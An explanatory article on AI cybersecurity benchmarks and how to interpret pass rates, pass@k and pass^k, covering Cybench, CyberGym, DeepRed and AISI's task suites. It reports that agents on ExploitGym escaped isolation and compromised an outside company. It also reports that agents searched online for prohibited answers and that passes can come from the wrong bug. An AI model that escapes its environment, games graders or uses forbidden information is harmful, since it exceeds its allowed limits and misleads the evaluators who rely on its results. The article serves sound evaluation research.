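# Benchmarks of AI cybersecurity capability and how to interpret single-run pass rates

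## What a cybersecurity benchmark is and what a pass rate counts

A cybersecurity benchmark is a fixed set of hacking or security tasks that researchers use to test AI agents. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, issuing commands to a computer and reading the output. Each task has a specific goal, such as obtaining a secret stored on a server, and a program checks whether the agent achieved it. The main result is the pass rate, the share of tasks that the agent solved. AI developers publish these rates when they release a model, and governments and companies treat them as evidence of how much harm, or how much useful security work, the model could do.

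Many pass rates come from a single attempt per task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes this as standard practice for agents in research papers, model releases and public leaderboards, even though the same agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on another. Interpreting a pass rate correctly requires knowing how the test works and what the rate counts.

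### The five parts

A benchmark of this type has a task set, an isolated environment, a harness, a budget and an automatic grader.

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) is one example of a task set. It has 40 tasks from four "capture the flag" competitions, in which human teams race to solve security puzzles. Each task consists of a written description, some starter files and an evaluator that checks the answer.

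The environment is an isolated group of containers or virtual machines, which behave like separate computers. In Cybench, the agent runs commands in one container with security tools, and the servers it has to attack run in other containers on the same private network. Isolation gives every attempt the same starting state and protects outside systems, but it can fail. In 2026, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), agents working on the *ExploitGym* (2026) benchmark compromised the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face.

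A language model on its own only produces text, so it needs software, called a harness or scaffold, to act on that text. The harness sends the model the task, extracts the command from the reply, runs it, returns the output and controls how much of the history the model sees on the next turn. The Cybench harness, for example, kept the original prompt and the last three exchanges. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* states that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model working together. A score therefore reflects both, though headlines usually attribute it to the model.

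The budget limits how much an agent may use on a task, measured in turns, time, money or tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) allowed $3 in model fees per attempt and counted any attempt that went over that limit as a failure. A failure can therefore mean that the agent was stuck or that it ran out of money. Anthropic argues in an engineering post that two agents with different resources and time limits are not taking the same test.

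Finally, the grader scores the attempt, often just by comparing the agent's submission with the correct string. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) ran Cybench tasks with a grader that accepted any submission containing the right string, ignored capitalisation, and allowed three submissions per attempt. Other goals are harder to check automatically. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which introduces both a benchmark and a new system for running one, criticises existing systems because their graders are hard to adapt to check, for example, whether an agent has really taken over a machine.

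### One task, from prompt to grade

In an invented task loosely modeled on those in Cybench, the target is a small website where members of a sailing club keep private notes. The administrator's note contains a secret string, flag{low-tide-at-noon}. The prompt gives the agent its goal, the server's address and a copy of the site's source code. The copy contains only a dummy string, as in one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, so the agent has to get the real string from the running server.

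The agent lists the files, reads the code and finds a place where the site does not properly check a visitor's identity. This is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone do what the system's owner did not intend. The agent then sends the server a request that breaks the page in a way that confirms the flaw. That request is a proof of concept, an input that triggers a vulnerability without yet gaining anything from it. Over the next few turns, the agent develops it into a request that opens the administrator's account. The new request is an exploit, an attack that uses the flaw to get something an attacker wants. The agent opens the note, reads the string and submits it, and the grader finds a match and records a 1.

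The string is the flag. It works as a receipt: the agent should have no way to read it except by breaking in.

If the agent instead finds the flaw on turn 12 but is still adjusting its request when its budget of 30 turns runs out, the grader records a 0, the same score it would give an agent that never opened the source code. To capture some of the partial progress that all-or-nothing grading misses, Zhang and colleagues also wrote subtasks, which are questions about the intermediate steps, each with its own answer. In one run they print, GPT-4o answered four of five questions correctly on a task about a login page. It submitted the correct flag even though it had named the wrong file as the location of the main flaw.

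A score of 1 can also mislead, because the agent might have reached the flag through a different bug or found it in a file that the task's author forgot to delete. *ExploitGym* therefore treats a captured flag as necessary but not sufficient. Its software generates a new flag for the target and stores it where the agent has no legitimate access. A second AI agent then reads the complete record of the attempt and judges whether the exploit used the task's intended vulnerability.

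Benchmarks also differ in which step along this path counts as success. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an agent on SEC-bench Pro has to find a flaw and supply a working proof of concept. On ExploitGym, the agent receives an input that already triggers the flaw, and succeeds only if it builds an exploit that runs its own code on the target. A 50% pass rate therefore represents a quite different achievement on each benchmark.

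### Counting the passes

The single-run pass rate is the number of tasks solved divided by the number attempted, with one attempt at each. The denominator can differ between evaluations of the same benchmark. Cybench has 40 tasks in the original paper and 39 in the version that *Beyond Success Rate* used. An evaluator who excluded attempts that ran out of budget would also get a higher rate than one who counted them as failures.

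Pass@1 is the chance that one attempt solves a task, averaged over the tasks. A single run gives a rough estimate of it, and more runs improve the estimate. Evaluators who run each task several times can also estimate two other scores, again averaged over the tasks. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed.

Suppose the evaluators have recorded m attempts at every task, and write c for the number that succeeded on a given task. Let C(a, b) stand for the number of ways to pick b things out of a, which is zero when b is larger than a. Then, for any k up to m:

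pass@1 = the average over tasks of c / m

pass@k = the average over tasks of (1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k))

pass^k = the average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(m, k)

C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose a group of k attempts from the record. C(m − c, k) is the number of those groups with only failures, so subtracting their share from 1 gives the share with at least one success. C(c, k) is the number of groups with only successes. At k = 1, both formulas reduce to c / m.

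Take three tasks with four attempts each, where 1 marks a pass and 0 a failure:

| Task | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass^2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4/4 | 6/6 | 6/6 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2/4 | 5/6 | 1/6 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/6 | 0/6 |
| All tasks | 67% | 33% | 100% | 33% | 58% | 78% | 39% |

Four attempts make six possible pairs. On task B, only one pair (runs 2 and 4) contains no success, which gives 5/6 for pass@2, and only one pair (runs 1 and 3) contains two, which gives 1/6 for pass^2. Across all tasks, the same twelve marks yield a mean pass rate of 58%, a pass@2 of 78% and a pass^2 of 39%. The gap widens when k is 4, with pass@4 at 100% and pass^4 at 33%. An evaluator who had stopped after one run would have published 33%, 67% or 100%, depending on the run.

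Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), who introduced the pass@k formula above in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, warn that calculating pass@k from the success rate alone, as 1 − (1 − p)^k, gives a biased estimate. For Task B, where p = 1/2, this shortcut gives 3/4, which is lower than the 5/6 found by counting, because it in effect allows the same failed attempt into the pair twice. Applying the shortcut to the overall average of 58% introduces another error. It gives about 83% for pass@2, above the true count of 78%, because it treats a mixture of easy and hard tasks as if they were all equally hard. Readers therefore cannot work out pass@k from a published pass@1 without the task-by-task record.

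The two scores were designed for different uses. Chen and colleagues used pass@k to test models that write short programs, where a developer can generate many candidates and keep whichever one passes the tests. Their model solved 28.8% of problems with one sample and 70.2% with a hundred. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) later introduced pass^k to test customer-service agents, which have to be reliable, so one good answer in eight is not enough. GPT-4o succeeded about 61% of the time on the retail tasks, but its chance of getting a task right eight times in a row was only about 25%.

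Hacking is closer to the first case, at least for the attacker. An intruder may need to get in only once, and gaining access to the account shows which attempt worked. Real defenders may notice the failed attempts, but a benchmark of this type usually leaves that out. A company that lets an agent repair its software unsupervised has more reason to care about pass^k.

### Two kinds of luck

Two unrelated things could have changed the table. The agent might have behaved differently on another run, changing the marks within a row, or the benchmark's builders might have chosen other tasks, so the table would have different rows.

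The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes two scores in *New Report*, a summary of its February 2026 publication on evaluation statistics. "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on the questions in the set, and "generalized accuracy" is performance across the wider population of similar questions. For someone who cares only about tasks A, B and C, the only uncertainty comes from the agent's inconsistency, and running more attempts reduces it. Someone who wants to know how well the agent breaks into similar websites also faces uncertainty from the choice of tasks, and even a thousand more attempts at task A won't show how the agent would do on a task D. The standard error, the usual statistical measure of how far a score may be from the true value, therefore differs between the two scores.

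An average score doesn't show how much results vary between questions and how much they vary when a model answers the same question again. NIST gives an example from a general reasoning benchmark, where a group of models scored roughly 83% on each of two sets of questions. On one set, about reading simple tables, the models were fairly consistent on any given question but did much better on some questions than on others. On the other set, about spotting invalid logic, scores varied less between questions, but the models were less consistent on each one.

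The same software can score differently from run to run because language models normally choose each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much. Setting it to zero should remove the randomness, but Bjarnason and colleagues still saw scores vary between runs. They point to tiny rounding differences in the arithmetic and to how servers split up and batch the work. An agent's results also depend on how its tools respond and how fast. Small differences grow because each command affects the output that the next command builds on. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiments with programming tasks, two runs often diverged within the first few percent of the tokens.

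### Who uses the scores

Governments use benchmarks to test models. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that US federal agencies had until August 1 to set up a classified process for benchmarking the most capable models. Buyers also use the results. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a NIST notice about draft guidance, lists procurement specialists and business decision-makers among the users of evaluation reports. A firm might use such a report to choose between two automated security-testing tools. NIST also has an agreement with the General Services Administration, a federal purchasing agency, to support AI evaluation in government purchasing.

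Developers have the most at stake in these numbers because they use them to decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. OpenAI's safety rules define a "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which a model can reach in either of two ways. It can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, important real systems without human help, or it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a broad goal. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could no longer rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached this level, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security controls. On September 1, it rated Astra Critical, the first of its models to receive that rating. By then it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release,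 and it initially restricted the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers.

The definition of Critical contains no pass rate. OpenAI reached the rating by judgement, based on public and private benchmarks and on attacks on real software that its experts supervised. The benchmark figures it published count success in different ways. Astra's 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in a browser component, pools five attempts at each flaw and gives full marks if any attempt succeeds completely. Its 99.2% on SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, is a pass@4. When the outside security lab Irregular ran Astra on ten long attack scenarios, the model solved nine at least once, but its average success rate was 59%.

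## Puzzle tasks with a hidden flag

*NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024) dates the first capture-the-flag competition to the DEF CON hacker conference in 1993. The format has since become a standard way to train security specialists. In the "Jeopardy" version, which benchmarks mostly use, organisers publish a board of separate puzzles and teams earn points for each flag they submit. In the "attack-defence" version, each team protects its own machines while breaking into other teams' machines.

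Jeopardy puzzles usually fall into six categories. Cryptography tasks involve finding a weakness in an encryption scheme, and web tasks involve finding one in a website. Reverse engineering means working out what a compiled program does without its source code. In "pwn" tasks, the solver takes over a running program, often through a memory-handling error. Forensics tasks involve recovering data from damaged files or recorded network traffic, and everything else is "miscellaneous".

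The competitions already provided much of what researchers needed to test AI agents. Each puzzle has a clear goal and a flag that a program can check. Solving one takes a series of actions on a computer, which a multiple-choice exam about security can't test. The competitions also record how long people took to solve each puzzle, so researchers can rank tasks by difficulty without relying on the models under test.

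Automatic grading also makes the puzzles useful for training, since an agent can attempt them repeatedly and learn from its successes. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 81 papers and found that puzzle platforms are now used for both training and testing. A high score may therefore partly reflect practice at this kind of puzzle, even if the model has never seen the puzzles in the test.

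### How Cybench chose and timed its tasks

Earlier puzzle benchmarks were fairly easy. InterCode-CTF, for example, used tasks for high-school students that took its authors an average of 3.5 minutes each. Zhang and colleagues wanted professional-level puzzles for Cybench, and took them from HackTheBox's 2024 Cyber Apocalypse, SekaiCTF, GlacierCTF and HKCert. They used only competitions from 2022 to 2024, to reduce the chance that the solutions were in the models' training data. Nearly half the tasks were released after December 2023, the training cutoff for every model they tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

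Old competition puzzles often break because the servers they need no longer build or start. A broken task would count as a failure for every agent, so Zhang and colleagues wrote a solution script for each task and ran it automatically to confirm that the task was still solvable.

Cybench measures a task's difficulty by its first-solve time, which is how long the first human team took to solve it during the competition. The 40 tasks range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes, a 747-fold spread. In the first experiments, first-solve time predicted the agents' results well. Without hints, the eight models together solved 73% of the tasks that took the first team 11 minutes or less, and none that took longer.

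First-solve time has the advantage of coming from people's actual performance, but it is closer to a record than to a typical time, and it depends on who entered the competition. When GPT-4o solved a 52-minute task with hints, Zhang and colleagues noted that the task was hard to compare with the others because it came from a different competition.

The Cybench website still lists, for each model, the longest first-solve time among the tasks it solved. That figure is a maximum, so one lucky attempt can raise it a lot. GPT-4o's figure rose from 11 minutes without hints to 52 minutes with them because of a single task.

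### Three scores from one set of tasks

Zhang and colleagues reported three scores for each model. The unguided score is the ordinary pass rate, with no hints. For the other two, the agent answered the subtask questions on its way to the flag. The subtask-guided score counts only whether it then submitted the right flag, and the subtask score is the average share of questions it answered correctly. These are the results for the four strongest models in 2024, with one attempt per task:

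| Model | Unguided | Subtask-guided | Subtask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10.0% | 12.5% | 36.8% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |

Each score has a different leader. On the subtask questions, o1-preview came first, though it captured only four flags without hints.

With 40 tasks, each flag is worth 2.5 percentage points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's unguided lead over GPT-4o was two tasks, seven to five. In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave both models three attempts at each task and counted the best one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet again scored 17.5%, and GPT-4o matched it.

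Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did slightly worse with hints than without them. A tighter turn limit could explain the drop, since the model had 15 turns for a whole task without hints and five turns per question with them. The difference was a single task, so it could also be due to luck. One attempt per task isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Other ways to build a suite

NYU CTF Bench is five times the size of Cybench but draws on a single competition series, which New York University runs during its annual Cybersecurity Awareness Week. Shao and colleagues started with 568 puzzles and, by publication, had manually checked 200 of them, dating from 2017 to 2023. They measure difficulty by the points, from 1 to 500, that the organisers assigned to each puzzle.

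Zhang and colleagues object that organisers set these points by judgement, before any competitor has tried the puzzle. They compared one puzzle with the top difficulty rating in the NYU set to a Cybench task that the first human team solved in 45 minutes, far below Cybench's upper limit. Points do allow models to be scored alongside people. On the puzzles from the 2022 final, Claude 3 scored 1,500 points, above the median of 1,321 for the 53 human teams but below their mean of 1,773. Puzzles were worth up to 500 points each, so it may have solved as few as three. It scored zero on the puzzles from the 2023 final, which were newer than its training data.

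The two benchmarks also count success differently. Shao and colleagues gave each model five attempts at a puzzle and recorded it as solved if any of them worked. Their results by category add up to 10 solved puzzles out of 200 for GPT-4, the best of the five models. That 5% isn't comparable with Cybench's single-attempt scores, because GPT-4 might have solved each of the ten puzzles anywhere from one to five times. Its average success rate on one attempt could have been anywhere from 1% to 5%.

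The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has its own puzzle suite. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues noted that AISI's tasks weren't open-source, so outsiders couldn't readily run them. Keeping tasks private makes it less likely that solutions end up in training data but makes the results harder to check.

AISI sorts its tasks into four tiers: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. It describes apprentice tasks as suited to someone with less than a year of experience, while expert tasks typically require more than ten years. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, recent models had up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt on the two lower tiers and 50 million on the two upper ones, with scores averaged over five runs. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and released only to selected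 partners, succeeded 73% of the time on expert tasks. No model had completed any expert task before April 2025.

AISI also estimates how long each task would take a human expert. According to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it timed people on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. AISI then uses a model's results across the suite to estimate its "time horizon", the length of task at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the best models' horizons were doubling every 4.7 months.

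The time a task takes people is an imperfect guide to how hard it is for AI. AISI acknowledges that models do poorly on some tasks that people finish quickly, and easily complete others that people find difficult. Time also differs from expertise, since a puzzle might take an hour but require ten years of experience. This difference may partly explain why Mythos Preview failed about a quarter of its attempts at expert-tier tasks but completed the six longest tasks in the time-horizon study on every attempt. Another possible reason is that AISI received a newer version of the model between the two reports.

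### One name, several tests

Other groups have adapted Cybench, and the number of tasks varies between versions. *Beyond Success Rate* used a 39-task version and reports 117 attempts for most models, or three per task, but 114 for DeepSeek v4 Pro, equivalent to 38 tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview uses 35 tasks, citing infrastructure constraints.

*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025), which combines Cybench with several other tests, lists 38 tasks by name but describes its results as covering 35. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 46% is possible with 35 tasks (16 solved) but not with 38, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's 18% is possible with 38 (7 solved) but not with 35, so the number of tasks may have varied between models.

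| Evaluation | Cybench tasks | Attempts per task | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 40 | 1 in the main experiment | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 17.5% |
| Sanz-Gómez and colleagues | 38 listed, 35 in results | 1 (pass@1) | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 46% |
| Anthropic | 35 | 10 for Mythos Preview, 30 for older models | Claude Mythos Preview, 100% |
| *Beyond Success Rate* | 39 | 3, averaged | GPT-5.5, 94.1% |

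An agent that solves all 35 tasks in a subset could score anywhere from 87.5% to 100% on the full 40, depending on how many of the other five it solves. If the missing tasks were left out because they needed complicated servers, they might also be harder or easier than the rest.

The four results also came from different harnesses and budgets, so the table can't show how much of the rise from 17.5% came from better models. The rise is large enough to leave little doubt that most of it did, but smaller gaps are harder to interpret. For example, GPT-5.5's 94.1% and Mythos Preview's 100% come from different task sets and rules, so they don't establish which model is better at these puzzles.

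### When every task falls

In 2024, no model could solve a Cybench task without hints if the first human team to solve it had needed more than 11 minutes. By April 2026, Mythos Preview had solved each of Anthropic's 35 tasks on all ten attempts, for a pass@1 of 100%. While rechecking the benchmark, Anthropic found that its grader had marked some correct submissions as wrong, and it warned that its new figures for older models might differ from those it had published.

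Researchers call this saturation, meaning that scores are so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates strong models. Anthropic concluded that Cybench was "no longer sufficiently informative" about the most capable models and said it was considering whether to keep reporting results on such puzzles. It had already shifted much of its testing to whether models can find and exploit flaws in real software.

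A model much better than Mythos Preview would also score 100%, as would a slightly worse one that still solves every puzzle. Developers also lose some reassurance, because a perfect score doesn't show an upper limit on what the model can do. When agents failed every task above 11 minutes, those failures were imperfect evidence of such a limit. A perfect score also doesn't show that the model can break into a defended company network, because a puzzle usually tests one skill in isolation and nobody is trying to stop the solver.

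AISI had a related problem with its time horizons, which estimate the length of task at which a model starts to fail. Calculating a horizon requires some failures, and without a token limit the best models failed too rarely. AISI therefore kept the limit of 2.5 million tokens per task for this analysis, even though it knew that the limit understates what the models can do.

Even with the limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. It solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. The longest task in the suite would take an expert 12 hours, so AISI can't tell how well the models would do on one that would take a week, and its estimates for the two newest models have very wide upper error bars.

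A spending limit can also bring back differences on Cybench. In *Beyond Success Rate*, DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 86.4% of tasks with up to $2.10 in model fees per attempt, and 76.1% when the researchers counted only successes that cost $0.80 or less. Such comparisons help people choose an affordable tool, but they are less useful for estimating the most that a well-funded attacker could get out of the same model.

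### Credit for getting part of the way

Pass rates are just as uninformative when nearly every attempt fails. Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* with DeepRed, a benchmark of ten virtual machines from a public hacking-practice site. To finish a machine, an agent has to find a way in and then gain full administrator control, which gives it access to the final flag. In preliminary tests, no agent captured that flag on any of the ten machines, so every agent's ordinary pass rate would have been zero.

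Al-Kaswan and colleagues instead divided each machine into checkpoints, such as finding a password or getting a first foothold. They took the checkpoints from people's public write-ups of how they solved the machine. An agent's score is the share of checkpoints it completes, averaged over three runs per machine of at most 60 steps each.

The best of ten models, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, averaged 35%, and the weakest averaged 5%. To control costs, the study excluded models priced above $5 per million input tokens or $10 per million output tokens, so the 35% does not measure the strongest models available.

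The checkpoints also showed where agents got stuck, which final scores of zero would have hidden. Agents made most of their progress in the first 20 steps and then tended to lose their way. Some repeated the same failing commands, and some got into a machine and looked for the flag without first trying to gain administrator control.

DeepRed's 35% is a checkpoint score, not a pass rate, so it can't be read as a 35% chance of breaking in. An agent that completes half the checkpoints on each of two machines scores 50%, and so does an agent that completes all of them on one machine and none on the other, but only the latter has taken over a machine. Every checkpoint also counts equally, so identifying a running service on the target can earn as much as the final step to full control.

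Partial credit also makes grading less objective. Checking whether a submission matches a flag is simple, but deciding whether an agent has "recovered credentials" can require someone to read a long log. Al-Kaswan and colleagues had two people independently grade each of 60 logs. Early on, grading a single log often took several hours. The graders' agreement was high, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.78, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

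To save time, the researchers then had one language model summarise each log and another judge the summary. The best of the twelve pairings reached a kappa of 0.72 against the human graders, nearly as high as the graders' agreement with each other. Picking the best of twelve on the same logs probably inflates that figure slightly. Agreement depended heavily on which model wrote the summaries. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, kappa was 0.72 when Gemini 3 Flash wrote them and −0.26, worse than chance, when Grok 4.1 Fast did. A poor summary can omit or distort the evidence the judge needs.

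Graders can agree closely even when the checkpoints are wrong. A write-up might skip a step or describe only one of several routes, and graders following the same checklist would then all deny credit to an agent that took another route. Al-Kaswan and colleagues saw no such case in their manual grading and considered each of their ten machines to have a single solution path. Harder targets with several ways in would need a separate checklist for each route.

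Cybench's subtask questions avoid much of this because each has a fixed answer that a program can check. However, a question such as "Which file contains the login flaw?" also reveals to the agent that there is a login flaw. DeepRed gives the agent no hints, but its grading requires judgement.

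## Tasks that ask an agent to reproduce, find or repair known vulnerabilities

When developers fix a security bug in an open-source program, researchers can use the versions before and after the fix to grade an agent automatically. If the agent's input crashes the old version but not the new one, it has probably triggered the flaw that the developers fixed. Researchers don't have to plant a flag or judge a long log, so a benchmark can draw on thousands of old bug reports.

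*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains tasks built from 1,507 vulnerabilities in 188 software projects, including the encryption library OpenSSL and the video tool FFmpeg. In the main version, the agent reads a description of a known bug and has to produce a proof of concept for it. The developers of the Claude, Kimi and GLM models have since reported CyberGym scores.

### How a bug fix becomes a task

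CyberGym's bugs come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that has fuzzed open-source software since 2016. Fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs to see whether any break it. Extra checks in the program, called sanitizers, stop it and print an error report when it does something unsafe, such as reading memory outside the space it reserved. OSS-Fuzz saves the input that caused the crash, alerts the developers and keeps testing updated versions until the input no longer crashes them.

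The service picks up project updates daily, so the fix must be among the last day's changes. Wang and colleagues repeatedly halved that range until they found the first version that the saved input didn't crash. They compiled the versions just before and just after the fix. They then used GPT-4.1 to rewrite the developers' note about the change as a description of the bug, typically about 24 words long.

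The team dropped bugs whose notes were vague or covered several fixes, bugs it couldn't reproduce, and near-duplicates. Of the remaining tasks, 1,368 came from ARVO, an existing collection of reproducible OSS-Fuzz bugs, and 139 were newer ones that the team collected itself.

This source also limits what CyberGym can measure. Nearly all the tasks involve memory errors in C or C++ programs, because those are what sanitizers catch. The benchmark largely leaves out serious flaws that don't cause a crash, such as a website showing one customer's invoices to another.

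### What the agent gets, and how the grader checks its answer

CyberGym has four levels, and each adds to what the agent received at the level before:

| Level | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| 0 | The unpatched source code |
| 1 | The description of the bug as well |
| 2 | The error report from a crash that the bug caused as well |
| 3 | The developers' fix and the patched source code as well |

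Level 3 is similar to the situation of an attacker who studies a newly published fix before most users have installed it. Level 0 is closest to searching for unknown bugs. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 at every level in OpenHands, a general-purpose coding harness. It solved 3.5% of tasks at Level 0, 9.4% at Level 1, and a higher percentage at Levels 2 and 3, where it had extra material.

Level 1 is the main test, and nearly all published scores refer to it. The median task has about 387,000 lines of code. The agent has to find the faulty code and build an input that gets through the program's earlier processing to reach it. It can try inputs on the unpatched program as often as its budget allows and read the error messages, so a single attempt can include dozens of failed guesses.

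The grader runs the agent's final input on both versions, and the task counts as solved only if the unpatched version crashes and the patched one doesn't. At Level 1 the agent isn't supposed to learn how the patched version behaved, since that would tell it whether it had hit the right bug. Tencent (2026) first reported 85.1% for its security system, Xuanwu Atuin AI, then learned from the CyberGym team that part of the run had used this kind of feedback. Without that feedback, the system scored 84.0%.

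### When the right crash comes from the wrong bug

The comparison assumes that the two versions differ only in the fix for the target bug. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, tested that assumption by giving Zhipu's GLM-5.3 model one attempt at each of the 1,507 tasks and checking whether each crash came from the intended bug. They counted a crash as a hit if its error report matched the original in crash type and in the three functions nearest the crash. For nearly all the others, a second language model read the code and traced the cause.

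| What the final input did | CyberGym's grade | Tasks | Judged to trigger the intended bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashed only the unpatched version | Pass | 1,286 | 1,187 |
| Crashed both versions | Fail | 149 | 20 |
| Didn't crash the unpatched version, or no valid input | Fail | 72 | not assessed |

GLM-5.3 scored 85.3% under CyberGym's own rule and 78.8% when counting only the passes judged to involve the intended bug. Of the 99 excluded passes, 89 appeared to involve a different bug and 10 didn't produce enough evidence to tell.

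One of the 89 was a task about HarfBuzz, a program that arranges text on screen. The description concerned one kind of table in a font file, but GLM-5.3's input contained no such table. The input crashed a different part of the font reader and passed only because the patched version happened to include a separate fix for that part.

An agent can also fail the comparison after finding the right bug. If the developers' fix covered only some of the ways to trigger the bug, a correct input may crash both versions. Wang and colleagues found 18 incomplete fixes and replaced the patched versions in those tasks with later ones. Ding and Wu believe many more remain. They judged that 22.4% of all tasks had a description, fix or program version that didn't properly match the target bug.

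Ding and Wu haven't independently validated the language model's verdicts on which bug each input triggered, so 78.8% is an estimate. It also comes from one run of one model. If other models pass by accident about as often, the problem inflates every model's score without changing the ranking. But a model that tends to crash whatever it can reach would gain more than one that follows the description.

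Wang and colleagues found some new bugs by accident. In their experiments, 759 inputs crashed patched versions, and 35 of those still crashed the latest release. The team traced these 35 to nine previously unreported bugs. They then ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on the current code of 431 projects, without descriptions, and confirmed 7 new vulnerabilities found by GPT-4.1 and 22 found by GPT-5, including 4 found by both. GPT-5 had also done better on CyberGym, which the team takes as a sign that the benchmark predicts real-world ability, although a comparison of only two models is weak evidence for that.

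### The Level 1 record

Wang and colleagues put the best results in 2025 at about 20%, which combines two results from different task sets. Claude Sonnet 4, with extended reasoning turned off, solved 17.9% of all 1,507 tasks. GPT-5, with high reasoning effort, solved 22.0% of a random subset of 300 tasks, which the team created because one pass through the full benchmark cost about $3,000 in model fees. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 solved only 7.7% of the same subset.

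Later reports mostly use the full set. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview one attempt at each of the 1,507 tasks and reported a score of 83%, up from 67% for Claude Opus 4.6. The full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI released to vetted defenders in June, scored 85.6%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. The table gives the harness, task count and number of attempts where known.

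| Date | Model | Harness | Tasks | Attempts per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | OpenHands | 1,507 | — | 17.9% |
| 2025 | GPT-5, high reasoning | OpenHands | 300 | — | 22.0% |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | — | 1,507 | 1 | 83% |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5-Cyber | — | — | — | 85.6% |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | — | — | — | 83.8% |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.1 | Xuanwu Atuin AI | 1,506 | 1 | 84.0% |
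| November 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Code | 1,507 | 1 | 85.3% |

Both figures cover the full set of tasks, so an easier selection can't explain the rise from 17.9% to 83%. The harnesses and budgets did change, and they can affect scores a great deal. Zhipu had reported 68.7% for GLM-5.1 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, and the same model scored 15.3 points higher in Tencent's system. Tencent credits its design, in which a manager agent divides the work among specialised agents. But Tencent has a product to promote, and it compared its own run with Zhipu's published figure, so other differences in the setup could account for part of the gap.

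The "one attempt" counted for a task was sometimes a rerun. Tencent repeated 162 attempts that ended in technical failures and 127 in which the agent had looked up prohibited information online. It left internet access open, told agents not to search for the known bugs, and had AI models review every successful run for violations. A manual check of 50 runs that had passed this review found no further lookups, but a sample of that size could easily miss a problem affecting a few percent of such runs.

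The public leaderboard on Wang and colleagues' website lists the number of trials per task and counts a task as solved if any trial succeeds. An entry with more than one trial is therefore a pass@k score and isn't comparable with Mythos Preview's 83%.

In the 2025 paper, Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 in four different harnesses, which achieved similar scores. Together the four solved 18.4% of tasks, nearly double the best individual result, and the team concluded that the harnesses had complementary strengths. But some of that gain would probably have appeared if they had run a single harness four times, because each new attempt is another chance to solve a task. They would need to run each harness repeatedly to tell how much of the gain came from differences between the harnesses.

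All the bugs and their fixes are public, so models may have seen the answers in training. Wang and colleagues checked for this by comparing success rates on bugs disclosed before and after each model's training cutoff, and found no statistically significant differences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly better on the newer bugs, while GPT-4.1 solved 9.7% of the older tasks and 5.6% of the 142 newer ones. With so few newer tasks, the comparison could miss a real effect, so it doesn't rule out contamination.

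The security company depthfirst reports in *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* that several companies were claiming scores above 90% by August 2026. It argues that a gap between 90% and 95% may mostly reflect tuning to the benchmark, partly because some of the remaining tasks are faulty. Smaller gaps could also be due to chance. The 1.8-point gap between GPT-5.5-Cyber and Claude Mythos 5 would be about 27 tasks on the full set, and judging whether it is more than luck requires comparing the two models' results task by task.

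### Finding a bug and fixing it

At Level 1, somebody has already found the bug, decided that it matters and described it, and the agent doesn't have to repair it. depthfirst wants benchmarks to test all of these steps and to count false alarms, since a tool that reports fifty nonexistent bugs for each real one wastes its users' time.

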